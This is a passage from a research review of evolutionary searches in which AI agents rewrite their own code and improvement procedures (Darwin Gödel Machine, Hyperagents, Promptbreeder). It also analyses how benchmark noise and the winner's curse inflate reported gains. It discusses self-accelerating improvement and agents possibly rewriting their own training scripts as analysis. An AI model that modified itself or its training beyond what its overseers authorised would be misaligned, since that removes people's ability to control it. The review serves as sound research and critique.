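Even when a search chooses parents well, the branches of its tree don't share improvements. If one branch finds a better editor and another finds a better way to run tests, no agent has both unless one branch rediscovers the other's improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by selecting two parents at a time and letting them share their experience.

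The selection step ranks agents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. To measure novelty, the system records which test tasks each agent solves and compares these records by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most like it. An agent that scores 60% with a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and one that scores 45% with a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. The second ranks higher because the set of tasks it solves is more unusual. The two top-ranked agents always become the parents. Having children carries no direct penalty, but children that solve the same tasks as their parent reduce its novelty, which has a similar effect.

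Each parent contributes the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. Both parents receive all of this material. The o1 model reads it and suggests changes for each parent, and each parent then produces one child.

On SWE-bench Verified, the group search's best agent scored 71.0%, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that created the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues also identified nine useful tool features that appeared during the searches. The group search's best agent had eight of them, and the tree search's best agent had five. The other four also appeared in the tree, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent.

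These differences are large. However, the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% is not all due to evolution, because both searches switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through. The switch came at the same stage in both searches, so it should not favour either one. The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, since 56.7% is 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives 71.0%. The Polyglot scores do not have this problem. The searches also chose parents differently, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

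In another test, the researchers put a bug into one agent's code and counted the iterations needed to repair it. The group search took 1.4 iterations on average and the tree search took 5. Sharing gave a real advantage here, but the case was rather easy because the parent group also included a bug-free agent whose code could guide the repair.

### Controlled comparison in the Mendel Gödel Machine

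The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence used to make each edit. A single failure may be due to a hard task or an unlucky choice by the model, rather than a flaw in the scaffold that every descendant will inherit. Liu and colleagues try to separate inherited flaws from these other causes using records of past attempts, much as Gregor Mendel used controlled crosses of pea plants to separate inherited traits from other influences.

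An edit can draw on one agent's attempts at two tasks, or on attempts at one task by agents from two lineages. If an agent fails two tasks in the same way, its scaffold is probably the cause. In a comparison between lineages, the failing agent has to work out the change itself, as the system does not copy code from the other agent. When all types of evidence are available, each type of comparison is the basis for 45% of edits, and a single failure is the basis for the other 10%. The comparisons require no extra tests because they use attempts already in the archive.

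In one Polyglot run, two lineages failed an exercise about whether two chess queens can attack each other. A descendant in one lineage learned to treat the tests as exact specifications of names, values and error messages, and then solved the exercise. A later comparison with that lineage led a failing agent in the other lineage to produce a child that also solved it.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a simple model in which an agent has L parts, each either correct or faulty, and a task needs k of them to be correct. With L = 100 and k = 5, one failed task narrows the fault to five parts. If only one is faulty, a random choice among them finds it with probability 1/5. Now suppose that two failures share the same fault. It must lie among the parts that both tasks need, and the expected number of these is

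1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1) = 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16

The chance of choosing the faulty part rises to at least 0.86. This assumes that the two failures have a common cause, which the system has no way to determine in advance. Language models also vary from one attempt to the next, so one agent may succeed where another fails by luck, and comparing them would then point to a false cause. In simulations where comparisons did not improve diagnosis, the Mendel Gödel Machine did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

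In the real experiments, both systems had 200 tests and 24 modifications. The Mendel Gödel Machine led by only three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench Verified, but by about 15 points on Polyglot. Its best Polyglot agent later solved 210 of the full 225 tasks, so the high score was not limited to the small subset.

It is harder to tell which comparison produced the gain. Polyglot accuracy fell to 79.7% without the comparison between tasks and to 74.6% without the comparison between lineages. The second result is lower than the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither comparison. Either comparing tasks helps little by itself, or scores differ by several points between runs.

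### How open-ended these searches are

People choose the goal and most of the conditions of these searches, which is one objection to calling them open-ended. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues set the benchmark, the frozen model, the first agent and the rules for choosing parents. They concede that the search is tied to a single objective, unlike what they call "true open-ended processes". The parent rule excludes any agent with a perfect benchmark score, so such an agent would have no further descendants.

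The space of possible agents is less of a formal limit, since Python can express any program. In practice, the search can only reach programs that the frozen model proposes, and Gurkan and colleagues found that some models cycle among a handful of designs when nothing selects for variety. These systems also reward only a narrow kind of novelty. The Darwin Gödel Machine counts an agent's children regardless of what they do, while Group-Evolving Agents compares agents only by which benchmark tasks they solve.

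The objection to the name "open-ended" is right, but it does not weaken the case for keeping an archive. Even with a fixed goal, weaker variants can lead to better solutions, and the greedy experiment gives some evidence that they do. The name applies only to how the search explores possible designs.

Some newer systems relax these limits. The Lean system changes its problems as the agents improve, moving from simple lemmas to university competition problems. This makes scores from different generations impossible to compare, so its designers also test selected agents on 244 fixed problems. In *Organon*, the selection rule can change. One run reserved between 30% and 55% of its choices for compact programs, and another used about 18% for children of failed candidates paired with instructions to repair them. People still decide what counts as success in both systems, through a proof checker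 in the Lean system and an official score in *Organon*.

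## Improving the process that makes improvements

Every evolutionary search over scaffolds has an improver, the part that turns an existing prompt or program into a new version. In ADAS, the improver is the meta agent, which stays fixed. In Promptbreeder, it is a language model that follows mutation-prompts, which also evolve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is the evolved agent itself, although the o1 model selects what to change.

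A fixed improver may run out of changes it can find, while one that gets better might keep going longer. Some researchers hope it could even speed up.

### How Promptbreeder evolves its mutation-prompts

Two of Promptbreeder's nine operators rewrite the mutation-prompt before using it. Fernando and colleagues call this hyper-mutation. The first-order form is

M′ = LLM(H + M)

M is the current mutation-prompt, and H is the hyper-mutation-prompt used to rewrite it. H is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". If M is an instruction to explain the task as a good teacher would to a child, the model might return a new mutation-prompt, M′, such as "Restate the task in short steps that a child could follow." Promptbreeder immediately applies M′ to the unit's task-prompt.

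In the zero-order form, the model writes a new mutation-prompt from the original problem description and a random thinking style, without using M. This gives the search a fresh start if its mutation-prompts have become useless.

Promptbreeder doesn't score mutation-prompts directly. A mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts in its unit win their tournaments, so a good one can be lost because it happened to produce one bad task-prompt. The hyper-mutation prompt, H, never evolves. Neither does the fitness function, so Promptbreeder can find new ways to produce variants but not new ways to evaluate them, as Fernando and colleagues point out.

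Promptbreeder tested what its self-referential parts contribute by removing them one at a time from small runs with ten units and 200 evaluations. It counted how often the reduced version scored higher than the full one at the same stage. On the math datasets, it tested four parts: hyper-mutation, the Lamarckian operator, the varied initial task-prompts and the random choice of initial mutation-prompts. Removing any of them usually lowered fitness, and the varied initial task-prompts helped most.

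The exception was GSM8K, where the search did better when every unit started with the plain instruction to summarize and improve than when the initial mutation-prompts were chosen at random. Several mutation-prompts on the starting list are instructions to produce surprising or unconventional results, which may not suit grade-school arithmetic.

Of the four parts, only hyper-mutation changes the improver during a run. A test on hate speech gives some idea of how much it adds. With the uninformative problem description "Solve the Problem", the full system scored 81.6%. Without hyper-mutation or either kind of varied initial prompt, it scored 68.7%. Restoring "online mutation", which apparently means hyper-mutation, raised the score to 70.4%, and restoring the random initial mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. The remaining eight points presumably came from the varied initial task-prompts.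 Hyper-mutation's 1.7 points could easily be chance, so Promptbreeder's gains seem to come more from varied initial prompts than from learning how to mutate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with a frozen improver

In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make every change. They still drew parents from the archive, so this version differed from the full system only in which agent made the changes.

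| Measure | Evolving improver (%) | Frozen improver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench score | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Polyglot score | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| Children still able to edit code (SWE-bench) | 51.3 | 32.5 |

The frozen version improved in the early iterations, then levelled off. The ten-point gap on Polyglot is probably real because it is much larger than the variation between runs of the full system, although the frozen version appears to have been run only once.

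A single good change, the string-replacing editor, might explain much of the difference. The frozen improver has to overwrite whole files throughout the run, so it can easily break the agent it is editing. A useful test would freeze the improver after it had acquired the better editor. If the gap disappeared, the full system's advantage would have come from fixing one poor starting tool, and continued self-improvement would have added little.

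The Polyglot result is harder to explain because the evolved scaffold barely raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that made the edits. Perhaps the scaffold made Claude better at changing an existing codebase, which Polyglot hardly measures.

One objection to the comparison is that both SWE-bench versions ran for 80 iterations, but the full run cost about $22,000 and the frozen run about $10,000. With the same budget, the frozen version could have run for more than twice as long.

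However, much of the extra money went to testing the better agents that the full system produced, rather than to more attempts at improvement. The full system produced about 41 working children, compared with 26, and each went on to at least 50 more test tasks. At the published rate of $350 for 60 tasks, the 15 additional children account for about $4,400. Strong agents also took the longer test and tended to cost more to run.

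Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates. The frozen run's early plateau suggests that extending it would have gained little, but they did not try this, and a second frozen run might have found a better lineage. The experiment is evidence that self-modification helps per iteration, but it does not show how much it helps per dollar.

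### Making the modification procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test scores as a measure of how well an agent can modify itself. This does not work outside coding, since learning to write better poetry does not teach an agent to edit its own code. *Hyperagents*, a March 2026 paper that shares two researchers with the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore splits the two skills between two agents in one editable program. A task agent solves the problems, and a meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself.

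The first task agent makes a single model call. The first meta agent has a shell and an editor that can already replace strings. Its instructions are little more than "Modify any part of the codebase", the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left. It has no separate diagnosis step, so it must decide for itself what to change.

In each iteration, a parent program's meta agent edits a copy of that program. The system then scores the copy's task agent and adds the copy to the archive. Changes to the meta agent don't affect that score. They matter only if the copy later becomes a parent, when its revised meta agent does the editing. Selection therefore acts on the meta agent only indirectly, as it does on Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts.

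One of the four test domains was coding on Polyglot. The median score across five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 search tasks, and the score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. These gains are similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but were achieved without its coding-specific diagnosis prompt.

In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The only robotics task during the search was walking forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. A reward based directly on height makes the robot stand still and tall, while a better one makes it crouch and jump.

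The system evolved agents for paper review and robotics together, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives median test scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
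| No archive | 0.00 (0.00–0.56) | 0.116 (0.000–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 (0.00–0.51) | 0.000 (0.000–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with adapted diagnosis prompt | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hand-designed solution | 0.63 | 0.348 |

Freezing the meta agent or removing the archive made the results significantly worse in both domains, but the zeros in paper review exaggerate the effect. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One evolved version that accepted 99% of papers still got 49% right, so much of the rise to 0.71 came from learning to format answers correctly. The frozen meta agent usually failed to achieve even that, which suggests its one-line instruction was weak.

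The adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger comparison. The researchers rewrote its diagnosis prompt by hand to cover tasks other than coding, and its agents could still modify their own code. Hyperagents had higher medians in both domains, but neither difference was statistically significant. The evolved modification procedure did about as well as one that people had adapted to the task, which is useful for tasks where nobody has adapted one.

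In a further experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Every run soon produced a variant of a classic rule called upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. These runs scored an average of 0.491 across the two domains, between random choice (0.428) and the hand-written rule (0.532), but the differences were not significant either.

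Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, apply the same idea to the design of optimization algorithms. Their hyper agent edits its own instructions and those of a task agent, which then rewrites an algorithm's code. They report that the evolved algorithms beat human-designed ones on three kinds of optimization problem. In their pseudocode, the algorithm to be modified comes from a tree of earlier versions, but a single pair of agents seems to carry over from one iteration to the next. If so, a harmful edit to the hyper agent would affect every branch, whereas in *Hyperagents* it affects only the descendants of one program.

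### Whether improvement procedures carry over

The best evidence that a meta agent has become better at making improvements comes from giving it a new kind of task. *Hyperagents* reserves its fourth domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, for this purpose. The agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

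They measure a meta agent's skill by the improvement it achieves within k attempts:

imp@k = max E(A′, T) − E(A, T)

A is the starting task agent, A′ is any of the k new agents produced from A and its descendants, and E is the score on the tasks T. In practice, the researchers choose the best new agent on validation tasks and report its gain on separate test tasks. The meta agent stays fixed, so the measure reflects only its skill at improving task agents, not any improvement to itself.

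To pick programs to transfer, they looked for ones with successful descendants in the paper review and robotics runs:

G(i) = average of (αⱼ − αᵢ) · 0.6^d

Here αᵢ is the program's score, αⱼ is a descendant's score, and d is the number of generations between them. If a descendant two generations later scores 0.20 higher, the gain counts as 0.072. The discount favours programs whose descendants improve soon, since later gains may come more from the changes made in between.

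The researchers then transferred the whole program, only its task agent or only its meta agent. To separate the two, they went through the code changes in the program's lineage and removed those that affected the other part. These are the gains after 50 attempts at mathematics grading:

| Part transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
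| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and it worked in every run. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of zero in the same test. The meta agents had never worked on mathematics grading, so this result is much more direct evidence than a rising benchmark score that the improver got better.

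The practices the meta agents had learned resemble ordinary engineering. Some kept a table of scores from earlier generations, and others wrote notes to read before making the next change. One set of notes recorded that generation 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was more balanced, and generation 66 had overcorrected and accepted 94%. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. Another meta agent added an automatic warning that appeared when almost all predictions were the same.

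The gain again looks larger than it is, because the untrained task agent scored zero due to formatting. Another test avoided this problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a hand-designed grader that already worked. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is real but modest, and it is unclear how much the transfer contributed without a matching run by an untrained meta agent.

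The advantage of transfer also shrank in longer runs. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, those that started with transferred programs reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. Experience from other domains gave the search a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the final score.

### The argument for acceleration

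Both *Hyperagents* and Zhang and colleagues present self-accelerating improvement as a long-term aim. The argument for it can be set out in five premises:

1. The search can change its own improver.
2. Some of these changes make the improver better at finding improvements.
3. Descendants inherit these changes, and selection preserves enough of them.
4. A better improver speeds up the search for further improvements to itself by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.
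5. No fixed part of the system stops progress first.

A system's design determines how much of its improver it can change. Promptbreeder can change a small part, the Darwin Gödel Machine a larger part, and *Hyperagents* the whole modification procedure. The transfer experiment strongly supports the idea that such changes can produce a better improver. The results of the frozen runs are consistent with this, though a repaired editor or a more detailed instruction might also explain them. Descendants inherit these changes straightforwardly, but selection is less reliable because it is based on task scores and can discard a good meta agent paired with a poor task agent.

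The argument for acceleration depends most on the premise that the improver's skill will keep growing faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, and this premise has the least support. If an improver's success rate doubles from one useful edit in ten to one in five, but the remaining improvements are three times as hard to find, progress still slows down.

None of these runs shows acceleration. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, node 24 scored 40.5%. If nodes are numbered in the order they were created, the first 24 iterations added about 20 points and the remaining 56 added fewer than 10. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-acceleration and that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations.

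An improver may still be getting better when the score flattens, because the unsolved tasks are usually the hardest. A better test would take meta agents from several points in a run, say after 0, 50, 100 and 150 iterations, and measure each one's imp@50 on the same new task. It would also need to hold computation constant, since evolved agents can make more model calls in each iteration. Steady increases in imp@50 would show continuing improvement, and growing increases would suggest acceleration. The published comparison includes only the original meta agent and one later version from each run, so it shows that the improver got better but not how the pace changed.

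The frozen model also limits the quality of every proposed edit, and a fixed set of tasks eventually leaves little room for improvement. *Hyperagents* tentatively attributes the plateau to its tasks and scoring, and suggests evolving both along with the agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts and so replace the model, but they did not try this because of the computation required.

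## Evaluation noise and the selection of lucky winners

All of these searches use benchmark scores both to choose parents and to judge the final agent. Every score depends partly on luck, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to keep lucky ones.

### Two sources of chance

Part of the luck comes from the model's random choice of words, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The rest comes from the choice of tasks. A set of 50 tasks is only a sample of those that could have been used, and a different 50 would have given a different score. Repeating the same tasks averages out the model's randomness but not the effect of which tasks were chosen, whereas using a larger set of tasks reduces both.

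If an agent would solve a share p of all such tasks, its score on n randomly drawn tasks has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The measured score typically differs from p by about this much. For an agent that truly solves 30% of tasks and attempts 50, the difference is 6.5 percentage points.

Now suppose that a search has produced 40 agents that each have a true solve rate of 30%. The highest of 40 random scores lies on average about 2.2 standard errors above the mean, so the top scorer will get about 44%. On fresh tasks it would fall back to about 30%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each agent's score is unbiased, but picking the highest one favors agents that were lucky.

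The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 search tasks but 30.7% on the full set of 225, and the winner's curse probably explains part of the gap. The first agent, which was not selected for its score, did about equally well on both sets, so the full set is not simply harder. The full set also appears to include the 50 search tasks, so the winner's score on new tasks was probably lower still. If it solved the same 19 search tasks both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. Some of the drop may be overfitting, meaning changes that really help on the search tasks but not elsewhere, and the two scores are not enough to separate this from luck.

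Luck alone cannot explain the whole rise from the first agent to the best one. If 80 agents were no better than the first, the luckiest would score about 26% on 50 Polyglot tasks, well short of the 38.0% scored by the search's best agent. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the luckiest would score about 27%, while the best agent scored 50.0%.

### The breeder's equation

A farmer who breeds from the cows that gave the most milk last year has a similar problem. Some of those cows have good genes, while others just had a good summer, which their calves will not inherit. The breeder's equation predicts how much a round of selection achieves:

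R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the chosen parents' average score minus the average of their whole generation. R, the response, is their offspring's average score minus that same generation's average. The heritability h² is the share of the differences in score that passes to offspring. If the chosen agents scored 10 points above their generation's average and h² is 0.37, their offspring should score about 3.7 points above that average.

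A child agent starts as an exact copy, so before any edit it has all of its parent's true ability and none of its luck. In this simple case, heritability equals the real share of the variance in scores:

h² = V(true) / ( V(true) + V(noise) )

Suppose agents' true ability averages 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points and so a variance of 25. With 50 tasks, the noise variance is 42, so differences in true ability account for about 37% of the variance in scores. With 200 tasks, the noise variance falls to 10.5 and that share rises to about 70%. The table shows what a search would get by picking the highest-scoring of 40 agents.

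| Tasks per agent | Standard error | Real share of variance | Winner's measured score | Winner's expected true ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 37% | 48% | 37% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 70% | 43% | 39% |

Selecting with the longer test yields a slightly better agent with a lower score, because luck inflates the score less. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gets some of the same benefit by pooling the results of a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

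These figures are approximate because all the agents in a search usually attempt the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every score without changing the ranking, so real differences between agents are easier to detect than the formula suggests. Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, which applies the breeder's equation to systems that rewrite their own instructions. When they compared several new candidates with the current instruction, roughly half of the error variance was common to all the candidates.

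Noise also appears to be lower in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs than the formula predicts. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* compares parents and children on the SWE-bench tasks they both attempted. In the version without an archive, the change in score had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, whereas independent samples of the same size would have given about 7. Some of that variation may reflect real effects of the edits, so 3.3 points is an upper limit on the noise in that run.

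Testing every agent on the same tasks also has a drawback. If an agent happens to suit the 50 search tasks, its descendants inherit that fit, which can look like general ability in every later test on those tasks. In the full SWE-bench run, a parent that scored 10 points higher than another tended to have children that scored 6.5 points higher. This slope of 0.65 is a fair estimate of heritability on the search tasks, but it could be lower on new tasks.

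Heritability requires reliable measurement, but it also requires edits that preserve what made the parent good. If edits usually destroyed it, selection would achieve little even if each agent were tested on 10,000 tasks. Edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine were quite destructive. Out of about 58 SWE-bench tasks, a typical working edit fixed seven that the parent had failed but broke six that the parent had solved. The average edit raised the score by 1.1 points.

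Selection can still make progress with edits like these, as long as some are much better than others. The same analysis includes a simulation of the SWE-bench run in which the average effect of an edit was exactly zero. The median best score across the simulated runs was 51%, with most runs between 37% and 65%, and the real run reached 50.0%. The simulation's settings came from the same logs, so it shows only that such edits would have been enough to reach the real run's score.

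Edits also showed no sign of tending to fix the failures they were based on. In 145 edits across six runs, the child solved the task that prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and its parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress therefore seems to come more from selection than from accurate diagnosis, although o1 was instructed to propose general improvements.

### How far searches overstate their own gains

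Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse directly. In their main study, Qwen models wrote four new versions of an instruction in each generation, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also tested the results on 600 held-out questions. When the search compared versions on only 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

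The problem is worst when little real improvement is left to find. With an already competent starting instruction and 16 questions, a newer Qwen model appeared to gain 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 at sorting bank customers' requests. Its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

GEPA's validation scores had the same fault. With 16 validation questions, the validation score on the banking task rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, it rose by 6.2 points for a program that had become 0.9 points worse. This doesn't affect the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which they measured on separate test sets.

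A larger selection set made the reported scores more accurate but did not always lead to better instructions. Held-out gains grew with the size of this set when the Qwen models classified questions, but not when they solved GSM8K problems. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not improve whole runs either, possibly because a lucky winner is hard to beat on the questions it was selected on, so a search that reuses its questions is already somewhat strict. The remedy from Hu and Tang that takes the least compute corrects only the reported gain. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in that gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

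Randomness in the model's answers can make a new version look better than it is, even when the tasks stay the same. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) re-examined 16 searches on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. Half of the searches used GEPA, and the rest used SkillOpt-Lite, which evolves written advice for the agent. Each search tried each new version once per task. By the end, the searches had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues ran every version eight times on the same tasks, the measured changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

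Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 pieces of advice and tested each one 16 times on ten new tasks. Keeping the best advice for each task gave a success rate 3.3 to 3.4 points higher than luck alone would have produced, so some of the advice was better than the rest. In a second pool of 100, however, a selector that saw one attempt per task picked the better of two pieces of advice 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better.

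The contrast with the Darwin Gödel Machine probably arises because its edits had larger effects. The standard deviation of their real effects was about 6.4 points, roughly twice the estimated noise. A new editing tool can change the outcome on many tasks, while a paragraph of advice to an agent that already has good tools usually changes little. Selection can find large improvements with a few dozen tests but may miss small ones.

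### Two simple baselines

If selection is often this unreliable, an elaborate evolutionary system may do no better than a simple one. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two baselines. One, random sampling, gives a language model the same prompt many times, so that no program influences another, and keeps the best program at the end.

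Sequential sampling generates programs in batches, which contain 20 programs each on the mathematical problems below. The prompt for each new batch includes three programs and their scores, chosen at random from the programs in the last batch that ran successfully. After ten batches, the procedure starts over. Later programs can therefore build on earlier ones, but higher-scoring programs are no more likely to be chosen than lower-scoring ones.

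The first comparison used nine problems from the paper on AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind that evolves programs. One of them is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The two baselines and ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system, each had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five.

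So "competitive" describes sequential sampling fairly but somewhat overstates how well random sampling did. ShinkaEvolve was also run only once per problem, because the runs were expensive.

Evaluation noise plays almost no part here, since a computer can check exactly how good a packing is. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the methods perform alike because the way people set up the problem limits them all. When the researchers widened the class of functions to search for one inequality, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. Searching within the old setup had only improved it from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

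ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three runs without them. When two systems use different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the hints.

The second comparison is more relevant to agents. ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling each searched for a scaffold that would help GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. A scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question. Each search selected its winner on the 2024 questions, with three attempts at each, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 questions. They compared the winners with a majority vote, which takes the most common of five or ten answers from the model to the same question.

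All three winners lost more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the majority votes lost only about 5 points, so much of the winners' decline seems to come from selecting scaffolds that had scored well by luck. On the 2025 questions, every evolved scaffold did worse than the majority vote.

The researchers then ran the winning scaffolds ten times on each question. Accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than it had been during the searches. Random sampling had seemed the best of the three searches, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the randomly sampled one.

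Evolving scaffolds could still be useful despite these results. Voting suits AIME because every answer is a single number. It is harder for a coding agent to vote among patches that all differ, and voting does not give the agent a better editor. But question-answering scaffolds like those of ADAS need to be compared with a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls, and many evolved designs might not beat it.

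### The evaluation cascade

More testing would reduce the noise, but Gideoni and colleagues estimate that bringing the standard deviation of an AIME score down to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question, over 20 times the usual amount of testing. They instead propose an evaluation cascade, which runs every scaffold on a short test and only the most promising ones on a long test.

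Suppose a search produces 50 scaffolds. Giving each one 300 question attempts would take 15,000 attempts. Giving each one 90 attempts, and then the best ten another 300 each, would take 7,500. The short test is good enough to discard poor scaffolds, and the longer test helps tell the best ones apart.

Gideoni and colleagues choose among the finalists by "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. This guards against choosing a scaffold whose high average comes from a few exceptional runs. With the cascade and this rule, random sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

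A cascade works best if the final choice ignores the score from the short test, because some scaffolds pass that test partly by luck. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's staged testing, the final score on 200 tasks includes the first 60, so some of the early luck remains, though it is diluted.

### What repeated runs settle

The three Polyglot runs by Zhang and colleagues averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it is unlikely that one lucky series of edits produced the result.

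The repeated runs do not show how well the winners would do on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues do not say which tasks the 40.7% average refers to, but it is probably the 50 search tasks, since the figure is much closer to the published winner's score on those than to its score on the full benchmark. Each run picks its highest scorer, so the winner's curse affects every run. If the example of the 40 equal agents were repeated many times, the top scores would average 44% with a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so similar scores across runs can come from selection bias as well as from a real gain.

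Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much searches vary, with a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation of about 1 to 14 points. There is no estimate for SWE-bench because the main search ran only once.

Held-out scores from each repeated run would answer both questions. *RRSI* (2026) reports a small test of this kind for a system that evolves scaffolds, using two benchmarks that played no part in the search. On JobBench, the starting scaffold scored 36.0%, and the winners of two separate searches scored 40.7% and 41.3%. On APEX-Agents, the starting scaffold scored 34.2%, and the winners scored 37.9% and 38.2%. The gains are modest, but both winners improved on the starting scaffold on both benchmarks.

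Ranking one search method above another takes more runs, because the comparison includes both evaluation noise and the differences between searches. Zeng and colleagues estimated the two separately from 1,030 searches with seven methods. They write σ for the standard deviation of repeated scores of the same agent and τ for the standard deviation of true quality between separate runs of the same method. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold for significance, each method needs about

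N = 2 · (2.8 / Δ)² · (τ² + σ²)

runs. In the papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, a new method typically led its closest rival by 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on the easiest of their four benchmarks to measure, and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only 6 of the 171 published results they collected averaged more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, a table with one run per method would identify the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

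By the same formula, larger differences take far fewer runs to confirm. The Darwin Gödel Machine led the version with a frozen improver by 10 or 11 points, depending on the benchmark. If its runs vary as much as those on Terminal-Bench, three runs of each version would be enough to confirm that gap. It would take many more to confirm the leads of two or three tasks out of 60 that separate several of its successors.

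## Whether gains carry over to other models and tasks

The advantage an agent gains from a change may not carry over to the descendants that inherit its files. Developers release new models every few months, and deployed agents face tasks that were not in any benchmark. A new editor that helps only one model on one kind of bug report stops being useful when either changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a retained change as an improvement only if it helps in later work, and they ask for comparisons on held-out tasks under matched conditions.

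### ADAS agents on other tasks and models

Hu and colleagues tested the three agents that scored best on MGSM, the multilingual math benchmark, on other benchmarks without changing them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, or F1 for DROP.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Top MGSM agent | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5, 64.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1, 27.6 |
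| SVAMP (math) | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6, 80.6 |
| ASDiv (math) | 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9, 89.8 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4, 71.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0, 64.8 |
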